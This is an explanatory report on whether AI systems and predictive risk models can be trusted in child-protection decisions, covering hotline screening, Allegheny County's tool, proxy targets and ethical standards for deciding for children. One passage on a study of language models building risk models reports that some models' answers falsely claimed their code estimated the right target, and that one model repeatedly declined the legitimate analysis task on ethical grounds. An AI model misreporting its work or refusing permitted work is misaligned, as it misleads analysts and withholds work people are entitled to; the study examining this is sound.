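# Whether AI systems can be trusted to make moral choices affecting children's lives

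## Which decisions about children machines take part in

Public agencies make many decisions about children that the children and their parents cannot refuse. A child-protection agency decides whether to investigate a family or take a child into foster care, which foster home to use and when to close the case. Since the mid-2010s, some agencies have used software that estimates the risk to a child from past records. More recently, social workers have begun to use AI systems that write up their meetings and draft their reports. Whether to trust such systems with these decisions is a question of ethics as well as technical accuracy, because the decisions depend on what adults owe a child and how much intrusion a family should have to bear for the sake of safety.

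A teacher might call a child-abuse hotline about a seven-year-old who comes to school hungry, wears the same clothes for days and has missed two weeks of class. The hotline worker then has to decide whether an investigator will visit the home. Agencies call this decision screening. The worker either screens the report in, and an investigation follows, or screens it out.

Much of what the worker needs to know is factual, such as whether the child has really missed two weeks, whether anyone reported this family before and how that ended, and how likely serious harm is in the next year if nobody visits. Nobody can check that forecast on the day, but evidence can still support or weaken it. Other parts of the decision are moral. The worker has to decide how much risk justifies sending a stranger to question a child and look through the kitchen cupboards, and records can't settle that. If the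 mother has just lost her job, someone has to decide whether the empty fridge is neglect or a reason to send groceries. Statutes define neglect, but they leave room for doubt in cases like this.

More than 75% of US children placed in foster care enter on allegations of neglect, according to a United Nations report covered in StateScoop's December 2025 article *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* Many of those allegations stem from unstable housing, lack of food or other effects of poverty. Joanna Lack, who directs United Family Advocates (2026), a bipartisan US coalition that wants fewer children removed from their families, complains that the system struggles to distinguish between "a family that is struggling and a child ...".

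### Four degrees of delegation

A machine's influence on such a decision depends on how much of the decision the agency delegates to it. There are four degrees of delegation.

The least involved systems only give information to the people making the decision. Los Angeles County launched a pilot in 2021 in which a model shows supervisors of maltreatment investigations a family's case history and risk indicators earlier. According to Safe and Stable Futures, an advocacy group that promotes such models, the model does not direct what happens in the case, and supervisors can ignore it.

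A machine sets a default when its output stands unless a person changes it. Somerset Council in England uses a tool, Magic Notes, to turn recordings of meetings into case notes and reports, as the council describes in *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*. Social workers start from the machine's draft, and any errors they miss can enter the child's record. The default here is an account of the family rather than a decision about it, but later decisions will rely on that account. An agency can also set a default in screening by sending every report above a certain risk score to an investigator unless a supervisor objects.

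At a higher level of machine authority, the machine decides and a person reviews the decision. Indiana's Department of Child Services began a three-year project in September 2026 to build an algorithm that matches foster children with families. The tool does not exist yet, but staff will review its matches and override any they think unsuitable, the department's chief of staff said in Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). In principle this differs from a default, where a person still makes each choice but starts from the machine's answer. The difference may be small when staff are under pressure. In 2025, 228 Indiana children spent more than 23 hours in an agency office because they had no foster home to go to, and a reviewer with a child waiting has a strong reason to approve whatever match the algorithm produces.

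At the highest degree of automation, the machine decides and acts without anyone checking first. No child-protection agency is known to let a machine screen reports or remove children from their homes this way. The nearest examples are consumer products, chiefly chatbots that alert a parent when a child's messages suggest danger.

### Two kinds of system

The Los Angeles and Somerset tools use different technology. Los Angeles uses a predictive risk model, a statistical model that estimates from past records how likely a stated event is for a child or family. To build one, analysts take thousands or hundreds of thousands of past cases, note what the agency knew at the time and whether the event followed, and fit a formula that links the two. Most models need only what agencies already hold in their case-management systems, such as earlier reports, investigations, services and placements,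 according to FREOPP (2026), a US think tank that favours the models. Some also use criminal records or hospital visits. When a new report arrives, the software looks up the family, applies the formula and shows the worker a risk score, given as a number or a band.

The predicted event has to be one that the records contain. Jason Baron, a Duke University economist who studies these models, told StateScoop that a high score on one of them means a "very high likelihood of being removed two years later". That score predicts removal rather than harm, a difference that will be important later in this report.

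Child welfare agencies were scoring risk before predictive software existed. They have used checklists to estimate the danger to a child for decades, as *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), a study with people whom these systems affect, points out. A worker using a checklist answers a set list of questions, and each answer carries a fixed weight. In a predictive risk model, the answers come directly from a database and the weights are calculated from past cases.

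Somerset's tool uses a language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. It produces a summary from the recording of a home visit rather than estimating the chance of a specific event, and the same recording may yield a different summary on another day. It also makes different kinds of mistakes. It may leave out a bruise that a child mentioned, or add something that nobody said, which engineers call hallucination. With enough cases, an evaluator can check a risk score by counting how often the event followed, but there are no recorded outcomes to check a summary against.

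Such errors do reach the files. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by a British charity, mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Gemma, a Google language model, played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it wrote and summarised case notes. That finding concerns adults, but a child's file is largely about adults, and a summary that understates a mother's illness could change what an agency offers her family.

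### Errors and thresholds

To base decisions on risk scores, someone must choose a threshold, the level of risk above which the agency treats a case differently. Any threshold will misclassify some cases, either as false positives, which are flagged as dangerous although the harm would not have happened, or as false negatives, which are passed as safe although the harm does happen.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hotline receives 1,000 reports and that in 50 of them a child will be seriously harmed unless the agency steps in. The same model might perform as follows at two thresholds.

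| Threshold | Reports flagged | Flagged reports where harm would follow | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 40 | 260 | 10 |
| High | 100 | 25 | 75 | 25 |

Raising the threshold spares 185 families a needless investigation and leaves 15 more children in danger. A better model could reduce both errors, but with any given model, changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. Even at the high threshold, 75 of the 100 flagged families would not have harmed their child. Because serious harm is rare among the reports, a model can be right about most families and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

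The harm an error does depends on the decision. A false positive at the hotline leads to an unneeded visit, but at removal it means taking a child from home needlessly, so an agency could reasonably use the same score with a much higher threshold for removal. In its notice for the grant programme described below, the Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the US government lets each agency set its own thresholds. It asks grantees to explain how they will set them, how they will judge whether a threshold suits the jurisdiction, and when staff may override it.

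### Why children are a special case

Banks and courts score adults too, but the usual defences of that practice, that the person agreed to it or can challenge the result, do not work well for children. A four-year-old cannot consent to being scored. Ordinarily a parent consents on the child's behalf, but in child protection the parent is the person under suspicion, so the parent's agreement or refusal cannot settle the matter.

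The child also depends on the people the agency is judging. If the agency wrongly accuses a mother, her child suffers too. Shrounda Selivanoff, who works on legal representation for parents in Washington State and sits on the board of United Family Advocates, describes forced removals as traumatic for children and families alike. But children's dependence doesn't always count in favour of leaving families alone. If the agency wrongly clears a mother, her child goes home to the danger, and this error is worse because a small child can rarely call for help.

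Adults write the record, and children seldom see it. A false sentence in a machine-drafted note may survive for years because the only person who could contradict it is a six-year-old who does not know the note exists. Children also live with the results longer than adults do. Safe and Stable Futures urges states to keep old referral and investigation records for internal use instead of expunging them, so that staff can see patterns when new reports come in. That could protect some children, but it would also mean that a report about a three-year-old girl could count towards a risk score decades later, when she has children of her own.

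### The human alternative

Without a machine, a person still decides, and people make both kinds of error. The Administration for Children and Families calls professional judgement critical but "prone to error when used on its own", particularly where staff turnover is high and caseloads are large. Erin Dalton directs human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners have used a predictive risk model since 2016. She told StateScoop that "the gut" is just not that good at the task. Both claims are plausible, but they are assertions rather than measurements, and they come from an agency that funds the models and an official who runs one.

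Some figures support this, though less firmly than either side in the debate tends to suppose. According to United Family Advocates, more than two million US families go through an investigation each year, and most investigations end without a finding of abuse or neglect. Some of those investigations will have missed real harm, and others were reasonable given what the worker knew at the time, so not all of them should be counted as false positives.

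The other worry is racial bias. *Equity Concerns and Recommendations to Support Fair Practices* (Network for Public Health Law, 2025) reports that an estimated 37.4% of all US children, and 53% of Black children, go through an investigation before they turn eighteen. Biased screeners would produce a gap like that, but so would teachers and doctors who report Black families more readily, or a legal definition of neglect that catches the effects of poverty. To isolate the screeners' part, a researcher would have to compare decisions about children at equal risk. Testing for inconsistency would mean giving several workers the same report and seeing whether they agree. The national totals don't measure screeners' bias or inconsistency. They support the more modest claim that the present system investigates very many families without result and does so unequally.

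The realistic alternative to a predictive risk model is seldom a person working unaided. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families, reports that most US agencies rely on manual tools such as checklists and describes the predictive accuracy of these tools as "minimal". If that is right, a model need not be very accurate to forecast better than a checklist, but doing so would not show that anyone should act on its forecasts.

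### How widely agencies use these systems

In the United States, predictive risk models remain uncommon in child protection. StateScoop found in December 2025 that only a handful of state and local agencies had adopted them, including New York City and Los Angeles County. Idaho has since introduced a model statewide for use in intake and in supervising investigations. The American Civil Liberties Union's survey *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) found that predictive tools were in use in at least 11 states and had been considered at some point in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia. The two counts used different methods, so they are poor evidence of a decline.

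The federal government wants more child welfare agencies to use predictive models. In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, the part of the US health department that oversees child welfare, offered $6 million for ten pilot projects. *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) argues that the models can steer low-risk families away from the system and bring high-risk cases to attention sooner. Under the grant notice, only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, for $400,000 to $600,000 each over three years. The government is most interested in uses such as hotline intake, flagging high-risk cases during investigations, and matching children with foster homes. Grantees have to monitor and recalibrate their models and involve families in oversight. They may not spend the money on research related to "diversity, equity, inclusion, and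 accessibility", which may affect whether they can use it to study racial differences in a model's errors.

OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the winners as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. StateScoop gave 30 September 2026 as the expected start, so in late 2026 the projects are a few months old. Their aims vary. Nebraska intends to build a statewide platform without an outside vendor and use it to identify children at higher risk "before a crisis occurs", according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). This goes further than screening, because it could bring a family to an agency's attention before anyone has phoned in a report.

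Language models have spread faster, at least in England. By August 2025, more than half of English local authorities were using them to support social workers, according to LSE. CARE reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, counted 85 authorities using AI transcription in social care. These totals cover adults' services as well as children's. Somerset tried its tool with 20 staff in children's social care. The council reports that practitioners saved around 11 hours a week and that 95% of the staff in the pilot wanted to keep it. The council is a satisfied customer, and its figures don't measure whether the notes were accurate.

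For the institute's own study, researchers interviewed 39 social workers in 17 authorities and found similar enthusiasm. They also found that approaches to ethics and evaluation were "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. In *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), the institute's Imogen Parker accepts that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but warns of serious consequences where nobody reviews the output properly.

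## What makes a decision about a child a moral one

Two social workers can agree on every fact about a child and still disagree about what to do. One may think that a child staying with their mother is worth some missed meals, while the other does not. They may also disagree about whether the mother or a court should decide. These disagreements are moral because more facts about the child may not resolve them. Lawyers and medical ethicists have developed several standards for deciding on a child's behalf, which can lead to different decisions for the same child.

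An invented case shows where they differ. Sam is six and lives with his mother. She loves him and he adores her, but she is depressed and drinks. On her bad days there is no dinner. He has missed about a third of the school year, and his back teeth hurt because nobody has taken him to a dentist. Nobody has ever hit him. A foster couple in the same town, strangers to Sam but with a good record, would keep him until he is eighteen. A court has to decide whether he stays with his mother or moves in with the couple.

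### The best interests of the child

Article 3 of the United Nations' 1989 *Convention on the Rights of the Child* requires courts, public authorities, legislatures and welfare institutions to make the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in every action concerning children. The United States is the only country that has not ratified the convention, as the Chicago law professor Emily Buss (2025) notes in *How Do We Decide What Is in Children's Best Interests?*, though American law often requires decisions in matters such as custody to serve the child's best interests.

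"A primary consideration" allows for others, such as the claims of parents. England's Children Act 1989 goes further and makes the child's welfare paramount when a court decides about a child's upbringing. Some medical ethicists define the standard more strictly still, requiring the decision-maker to choose whatever does the child the most good.

The UN committee that monitors the convention explains Article 3 in *General comment No. 14* (2013). Officials must assess the individual child, whose interests may differ from those of children in general. They must also explain what they took the child's interests to be, which criteria they used and how they weighed those interests against other considerations. Failing to act counts as an action, so a court must justify leaving Sam at home just as it would have to justify removing him. The committee does not try to prescribe what is best for a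 child in any given situation, so the judge still has to decide what is best for Sam.

### Mnookin's indeterminacy argument

The American law professor Robert Mnookin argued that the best-interests standard cannot tell the judge. He made the case in *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975) and stood by it almost forty years later in *Child Custody Revisited* (2014). He treated the judge's task as a problem of rational choice. For each possible home, the judge would have to list the ways the child's life might turn out, estimate how probable each one is, and put a value on each for the child. The worth of a home is then a sum:

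expected value of a home = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome to the child)

Under the best-interests standard, a judge choosing between two homes should weight the value of each possible outcome for the child by its probability and pick the home with the higher total. Mnookin argues that in most custody cases no psychological theory confidently predicts how the alternatives will affect a child in the long run, and that even with accurate predictions, society has no clear consensus about which values to use. The standard therefore leaves the decision open, because there are no agreed probabilities or values to calculate with.

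Some made-up figures for Sam, with each outcome scored from 0 to 100, show how a small change in a forecast or a value can reverse the decision. At home he has a 60% chance of getting by with his mother (worth 80) and a 40% chance that the neglect gets worse (worth 20), which comes to 56. With the foster couple he has a 70% chance that the placement lasts (worth 70) and a 30% chance that it breaks down and he moves from home to home (worth 20), which comes to 55. Home scores one point higher, so he stays. A judge who puts the chance of a lasting placement at 80% gets 60 for the foster couple and sends him there. A judge who accepts every forecast but rates growing up with his mother at 70 instead of 80 also sends him there, because home then scores only 50. Better research might one day settle the disagreement about the placement, but it would not settle how much Sam's life with his mother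 is worth.

Many US states have tried to help judges by listing the factors they should consider. Mnookin cites the family-law scholar Katharine Bartlett, who found that the lists include every factor that could be relevant to a child's welfare and that most of the factors are themselves open-ended. Without weights for the factors, such a list doesn't help Sam's judge decide.

Mnookin did not think every case was like this. If one home exposes a child to serious harm, especially irreversible harm, and the other is safe, the judge needs no long-term forecast. If Sam's mother had broken his arm and a grandmother he knows well had offered to take him, the choice would be easy. Neglect cases are usually harder because the home is far from ideal, but living with strangers can also put a child at serious risk. Most US children who enter foster care do so because of alleged neglect, so the argument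 applies to a large part of what child-protection agencies do.

### Harm and parental discretion

Douglas Diekema, an American paediatrician and ethicist, thinks best interests is the wrong test for deciding when to overrule a parent. In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004), he points out that nobody requires parents to always do what is best for their children. He takes his own children in the car when he fetches his morning coffee, which exposes them to a measurable risk for his benefit, and few people would object.

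Diekema's alternative is a harm threshold. The state may step in only when a parent's decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the other options. He was writing about parents who refuse medical treatment, and for those cases he added that the harm must be imminent and the treatment must be necessary, proven to work and clearly better for the child than what the parents want. He also required that no less intrusive option can be enough, that the state act the same way in all similar cases, and that most parents would find its action reasonable. He thinks removing the child from home should be considered only after every other possibility.

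The law on removal already works roughly like this. An English court cannot place a child in care unless the child is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm because of inadequate parental care. American courts generally must find that removal is necessary to protect the child from serious harm. A judge who merely thinks Sam would do better with the foster couple could not send him there. Buss thinks the American rule itself rests on a judgement about children's best interests, since children would be worse off if courts could move them whenever another home looked better.

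A harm threshold does not avoid Mnookin's problem. In *How should we decide how to treat the child*, Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023) argue that it is at least as indeterminate as best interests. Harm is usually defined as a setback to someone's interests, so every dispute about a child's interests becomes a dispute about harm. Someone also has to decide when a setback is significant.

One of Diekema's own cases supports them. Colin Newmark, a young boy in Delaware, had a lymphoma that would kill him without chemotherapy. With it, his chance of survival was below 40%. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused the treatment, and the state's Supreme Court upheld their refusal because the chemotherapy was itself dangerous and would probably fail. Diekema acknowledges that one could disagree with the court's calculation. A judge who gave more weight to that chance of survival could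 have applied the same threshold and ordered treatment.

Diekema accepts that words like "serious" always need interpretation. He objects to the best-interests test because it directs attention to the wrong question, and he seems to be right about decisions to remove a child. Archard and colleagues defend the test for disputes about medical treatment, but they recognise that child protection is different because the state may change a family's rights and responsibilities for years or permanently.

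Lynn Gillam, a clinical ethicist in Melbourne, turned the harm principle into a practical tool in *The zone of parental discretion* (2016). The zone covers decisions that are not the best for the child but are good enough, and these are left to the parents. Gillam also considers the harm of overruling them. The guiding questions in a University of Alberta (2018) presentation on the tool include how resisting the parents would affect the child and whether that would be worse than what the parents wanted to do.

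Gillam applied the tool to a birth at 24 weeks in *Decision-making at the borderline of viability* (2017), a set of short commentaries by three ethicists. The question was whether doctors could give such a baby intensive care if the parents refused it. She compared palliative care that the parents supported with intensive care that they did not. She also warned that a child whose parents would not take him home might end up with one set of strangers after another. Her test is whether the doctors are "sure enough" that the parents' decision is "bad enough" for the child, and she thought that in this case they were not.

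The zone of parental discretion suits medical disputes better than neglect. The parents in Gillam's cases have made a choice based on their values, and respect for those values is part of the reason not to override it. Sam's mother has not chosen to let his teeth rot, so she has less claim to discretion than a parent who has considered a treatment and refused it. But the effect on Sam of being removed from her care matters just as much however the neglect came about.

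### The open future and the right to be heard

A standard can also look ahead to the adult the child will become. In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights in trust, which they cannot exercise yet but adults can violate in advance. For example, parents who never let a child learn to read have ruled out most occupations before he is old enough to choose one. Diekema reports that the ethicist Lainie Ross makes a similar demand. She allows parents to sometimes put the family's interests ahead of one child's, but requires them to give every child the skills and opportunities to form and carry out a life plan.

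This differs from best interests because a happy childhood can still leave an adult with few choices. But every upbringing closes off some choices. If Sam moves, he may gain ten years of regular schooling and lose any chance of growing up as his mother's son. Deciding which future is more open requires a view about which choices matter, so Mnookin's second premise applies here too.

Article 12 of the convention also gives children who can form their own views the right to express them freely in all matters that affect them, and adults must give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". In *General comment No. 12* (2009), the UN committee rejects any minimum age. Officials should presume that a child can form a view, and should pay attention to the play and drawings of children too young to put their views into words. They must also explain the options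 and their consequences. The child may refuse to take part, and nobody should question a child more often than necessary, especially about harmful events.

Listening to the child can improve the decision. Buss thinks children who understand what is at stake can sometimes weigh a degree of neglect against family bonds better than the authorities can. She also thinks children benefit when officials treat them with respect, whatever the result. If a court never asked Sam what he wanted, it wronged him, even if it chose the right home. With a predictive risk model, a hotline worker can have a score before anyone has spoken to the child.

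### Where the standards disagree about Sam

| Standard | What decides the matter | Result for Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests, in the strict sense | Which home offers him the better life overall | Depends on the forecasts and values; home by one point in the example |
| Harm threshold | Whether he risks serious harm that nothing less than removal would prevent | Stays, with help |
| Zone of parental discretion | Whether his care is good enough, and whether removal would hurt him more | Probably stays |
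| Open future | Whether he will grow up able to choose his own life | School comes first; goes if his mother cannot get him there |
| Right to be heard | Whether adults asked him and took his answer seriously | No fixed result |

Suppose the agency sends help. Sam gets breakfast at school, a volunteer walks him there and a dentist treats his teeth. The harm threshold would no longer justify removing him. The strict best-interests standard still might, because his mother still drinks and the foster couple would also read to him every night. If a court could remove him for that reason, it could remove many children from poor or unhappy homes.

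Suppose the help fails and a year later he still can't read. The open-future standard then points firmly towards the foster couple. The harm threshold may too, if the court counts lost schooling as serious harm, but judges could reasonably disagree about when a bad year of school is serious enough.

Sam says he wants to stay and look after his mum. He knows better than any official what the bad days are like, but he doesn't know what living with the foster couple would be like, and he may think it is his job to keep his mother alive. His wish deserves some weight, though probably not enough to settle the case. If he were fourteen, the same wish might well settle it. Age alone would not decide this, because the UN committee ties the weight of a child's view to the child's understanding, and some ten-year-olds understand their situation better than some teenagers do.

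### Predicting what the child would have wanted

When an adult has lost the capacity to decide, ethicists and courts can avoid some of these disputes by asking what the patient would have chosen. A relative or doctor tries to work this out from what she said and how she lived. Relatives often guess wrong, so the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical tool that would estimate a patient's choice from the choices of people like her. If such a tool worked, it would answer Mnookin's second premise for that patient, because the values in the calculation would be her own.

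Such a predictor would not work for Sam. Diekema points out that young children have never been competent to make such decisions and have never thought about what they would want. A predictor for adults estimates preferences that existed before the patient fell ill, and its designers can test it on people who are still able to answer. Sam has no earlier choice to estimate. He has strong wishes about tonight and tomorrow, which Article 12 requires adults to hear, but he has no settled view of how much schooling is worth giving up to live with his mother.

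A designer's prediction of what Sam will think at thirty may not settle the decision either, because the decision will shape what he thinks. He may be grateful for the education if he grows up with the foster couple, or grateful that nobody took him away if he grows up at home. He could approve of his childhood either way, and the prediction would then support both choices. Interviews with adults who grew up in each kind of home would be useful evidence of how such lives tend to go, and could improve the probabilities in Mnookin's sum. But they could not show which of the two possible Sams' values should count now.

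The problem eases as children grow. A fifteen-year-old may well have settled values, but adults can usually ask what they are. Prediction might be useful for a teenager who had formed such values and then fell into a coma.

### What indeterminacy implies for machines

Mnookin's argument that the best-interests standard has no determinate answer applies to human judges as well as to machines making decisions like Sam's. If a machine that computes an answer must be making it up, so must a human judge, who has the same missing probabilities and disputed values. Mnookin was worried about human judges. He wrote that a vague standard invites them to rely on gut feeling and on predictions and preferences they never state, and that it puts at risk the principle of deciding like cases alike.

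Indeterminacy may be a reason to prefer fixed rules, whether or not a machine applies them. Bartlett wants custody law to give explicit priority to past caretaking. Without that, according to the summary of her paper in Duke Law's *Abstracts and Papers*, the best-interests standard will go on producing subjective and inconsistent results. A court can at least establish past caretaking from evidence. A predictive risk model is consistent in a similar way, since it gives two families with identical records the same score whoever is on duty. The case for language models is weaker because their output can vary from one day to the next.

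Consistency also has drawbacks, because two families can look identical in the records and differ in what matters, such as whether the child is happy to see his mother. This is partly why the UN committee requires an individual assessment. Schneider (1991) observes in *Discretion, Rules, and Law* that the law often relies on discretion because rules that guide judges accurately can be hard to write. Bartlett's rule, for example, was designed for disputes between people who have both cared for a child, and it does not help a court decide when a lifelong caretaker is no longer good enough.

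Someone also has to choose the rule. A computer could do the sum for Sam, but only after a person had decided that life with his mother was worth 80 rather than 70. If the software applies 80 to every child, that moral choice has passed from a judge who hears from the mother to an official or contractor who will never meet her. The same would be true if a machine chose the number, whether or not it can weigh moral reasons, because someone would have decided to let it.

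Moving the choice away from the judge isn't always worse. A legislature that writes a harm threshold into law also settles a moral question in advance for thousands of families, but it does so in public and voters can remove its members. Buss argues that who decides often matters more than how the law defines a child's interests. Indeterminacy alone therefore doesn't rule out using a machine, but it does mean that the machine's answer about Sam rests on somebody's moral choice, so an agency using it needs to be able to name that person and their authority to make the choice. Whatever her legal right to challenge an automated decision, Sam's mother could fairly ask why her place in his life was worth 70, and someone would owe her an answer.

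## The difference between predicting harm and deciding what to do

The designers of a predictive risk model make moral choices for thousands of families at once. The best-documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child maltreatment hotline screeners in and around Pittsburgh have used since 2016. Researchers led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it for Allegheny County's Department of Human Services. The department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) contains their design papers, an ethical review and the county's replies.

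The score matters for only some reports. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, so hotline staff have a choice only about the rest, which mostly allege less serious neglect. Before 2016, staff could already look up a family's history, but nothing ensured that they did or that they weighed the same fact consistently, so they might consider a father's recent jail term in one case and miss it in another.

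### What the model uses and what it predicts

When a report comes in, the software gathers records on the children, their parents, the alleged perpetrator and any other adults in the home. The records cover earlier reports and foster placements, time in the county jail or on juvenile probation, and publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment. The first version also used records of welfare benefits. The second version, which replaced it in late 2018, dropped these and added birth records. Birth records show the parents' ages, the mother's education and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the birth.

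The designers chose which facts could count for or against a family mainly by testing whether each one improved the prediction. They tried more than 800 variables for the first version and kept 112. A judge might refuse to consider that a mother left school early, because that is not a fault in how she cares for her child. Race is the only fact the designers left out partly for moral reasons. Adding it made the first version slightly better at predicting removal, but it also raised Black children's share of the highest-risk group from 51% to 56%. The designers acknowledged that race still affects the scores indirectly, for example through criminal records.

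Choosing what to predict was harder. The designers cared about serious harm, but deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model. In about five years of data, only 21 children had died or nearly died more than 50 days after a report. The designers couldn't use confirmed neglect either, because the county had no meaningful definition of it for the less serious reports. So the first version predicted two events that the records did contain. It estimated whether someone would report the child again within two years if the agency screened the report out, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the agency investigated. The second version kept only the foster-care forecast, because DHS had found that new reports were less closely tied to serious abuse than foster-care placements were, and that Black children are most over-represented at the reporting stage.

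The designers also chose to have the model predict long-term risk. They left judging the immediate crisis to the screener, who has heard the caller, and meant the model to add wider context. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites research that found screeners based their decisions more on a family's present circumstances than on the long-term risk the tool predicts.

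### Removal as a proxy for harm

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped to build the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, describe its prediction target as a court-ordered removal within two years if the agency investigates. The county's current public web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as estimating the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years".

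Removal into foster care is an imperfect proxy for harm. A badly neglected boy may never enter foster care because his aunt takes him in, and another boy may enter it because his caseworker is unusually cautious. Because caseworkers and judges decide on removals, a model that predicts removal is partly predicting their decisions. If caseworkers have been quick to remove children whose mothers once had addiction treatment, the model will give these children higher scores, whether or not they were in more danger.

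Allegheny County DHS replies that a judge decides whether to remove a child, with lawyers representing the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency. This argument is only partly convincing, because judges rule on the cases the agency brings and on evidence its investigators gathered.

The county's better answer comes from hospital records. Among children whose highest score under the first version was 20, the top of the scale, 3.14% had visited the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh after a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who never scored above 1. The gap was much smaller for accidental falls, 5.25% against 3.79%, as one would expect if the score reflects danger from other people. But this comparison did not account for whether the injury came before or after the report, and an injury can prompt a report.

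For the second version, the designers also counted hospital visits that followed a report. The odds of a later visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high for high-risk children as for others (1.23 times among Black children and 1.60 among the rest). In the county's test data, high-risk children were about three times as likely as others to enter foster care. The score therefore seems to predict harm to some extent, but less well than it predicts removal. As a check, the designers looked at cancer, which a measure of abuse should not predict. They found no strong link overall and concluded that the tool identifies only abuse-related injuries. But among non-Black children, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group, a stronger link than for abusive injury, so the tool did not fully pass the check.

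### Risk if nobody visits

In the county's favour, the score may have been more informative about harm than it looks, because the agency investigated many of the high-scoring children and may have prevented some of their injuries. The same problem arises whenever someone trains a model on past cases, because earlier decisions changed the outcomes in the records. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency.

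Suppose an agency investigated and helped 100 children with similar records. Ten came to harm, but 40 would have if nobody had visited. A model trained on these records would put the next such child's risk at 10%, and a screener relying on it might decide against a visit that would help the child. The screener needs to know the risk if nobody visits, which is 40% in this example. Zhang and Coston write this as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with record X. A model trained on all past cases instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome given whatever the agency did.

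Zhang and Coston tested whether language models account for the difference when asked to build a predictive risk model. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description, a list of variables and ten rows of data, and asked for code. The child-welfare records were synthetic but based on Allegheny's hotline, and the outcome was a new report within six months. The right target was the risk of a new report if the agency screened the child out. Each model answered each version of the request at least 30 times. One of the 11, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, also graded all the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample of its grades. The shares of child-welfare answers whose code aimed at the right target were as follows.

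| What the request contained | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models tested in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the data only | 0% | 23% |
| Also a plain account of how screening affects outcomes and how staff will use the forecast | 51% | 100% |
| Also the formal target, the assumption behind it and the procedure | 99% | 100% |

Most of the newer models' successes without guidance came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which chose the right target in 24 of 30 answers. In 86 of the newer models' 150 unguided answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it, though 63 of those 86 included a warning to the reader. When the older models had some guidance about the setting, about 8% of their answers across all the study's settings contained misleading claims, nearly always that the code estimated the right target when it did not. One older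 OpenAI model declined the child-welfare task 43 times after raising ethical concerns.

Analysts tend to accept what a language model suggests. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been told to favour. The newer models' results suggest that the problem is easy to fix if the analyst knows enough to describe how screening changes what happens to children.

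The standard remedy is to train only on children whose reports the agency screened out. This assumes that, among children with identical records, the decision to screen out was unrelated to how they would have fared. That is doubtful at a real hotline, because the screener can learn things from the caller that aren't in the database. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to use this remedy, only 36% of the child-welfare answers mentioned any assumption behind it.

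The study deliberately sets the proxy problem aside. The target it treats as correct, a new report after a screen-out, closely resembles one that Allegheny dropped because it was too weakly tied to serious abuse. Allegheny now predicts removal from the home, which is closer to serious harm. But its model estimates what will happen if the agency investigates, and the screener wants to know what will happen if it doesn't. Neither target measures the risk of harm to a child whom nobody visits, and no agency has records that would show it directly.

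### From a score to a default

The software converts each child's estimated risk into a score from 1 to 20, with one-twentieth of the children in the development data at each score. The designers chose to rank children against one another rather than against a fixed standard of danger. If every family in the county became safer and DHS then recalculated the scale, one child in twenty would still score 20. The score may also seem more certain than it is. In the second version's test data, about 55% of reports in which a child scored 20 led to a removal within two years. Given one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, the model ranks the first higher about 76% of the time.

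Hotline staff see a single number for the whole report, the highest score of any child in it. The designers reasoned that staff have to consider the safety of every child named, and a low average could hide one child in danger. This puts large families at a disadvantage, because they are more likely to include a child with a high score. Only 15% of children score above 17, but 24% of reports met the second version's high-risk rule. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that reports about Black children tend to name more children, so using the highest score probably raises the scores on those reports too.

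Two default rules apply to the second version's scores. If the highest score is above 17 and any child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of the number, and the report goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides the default and explains why in writing. If the highest score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the screen shows a recommendation not to investigate. The designers excluded families with younger children from this low-risk rule, even though the high-risk rule covers them. Only 4% of reports met the low-risk rule.

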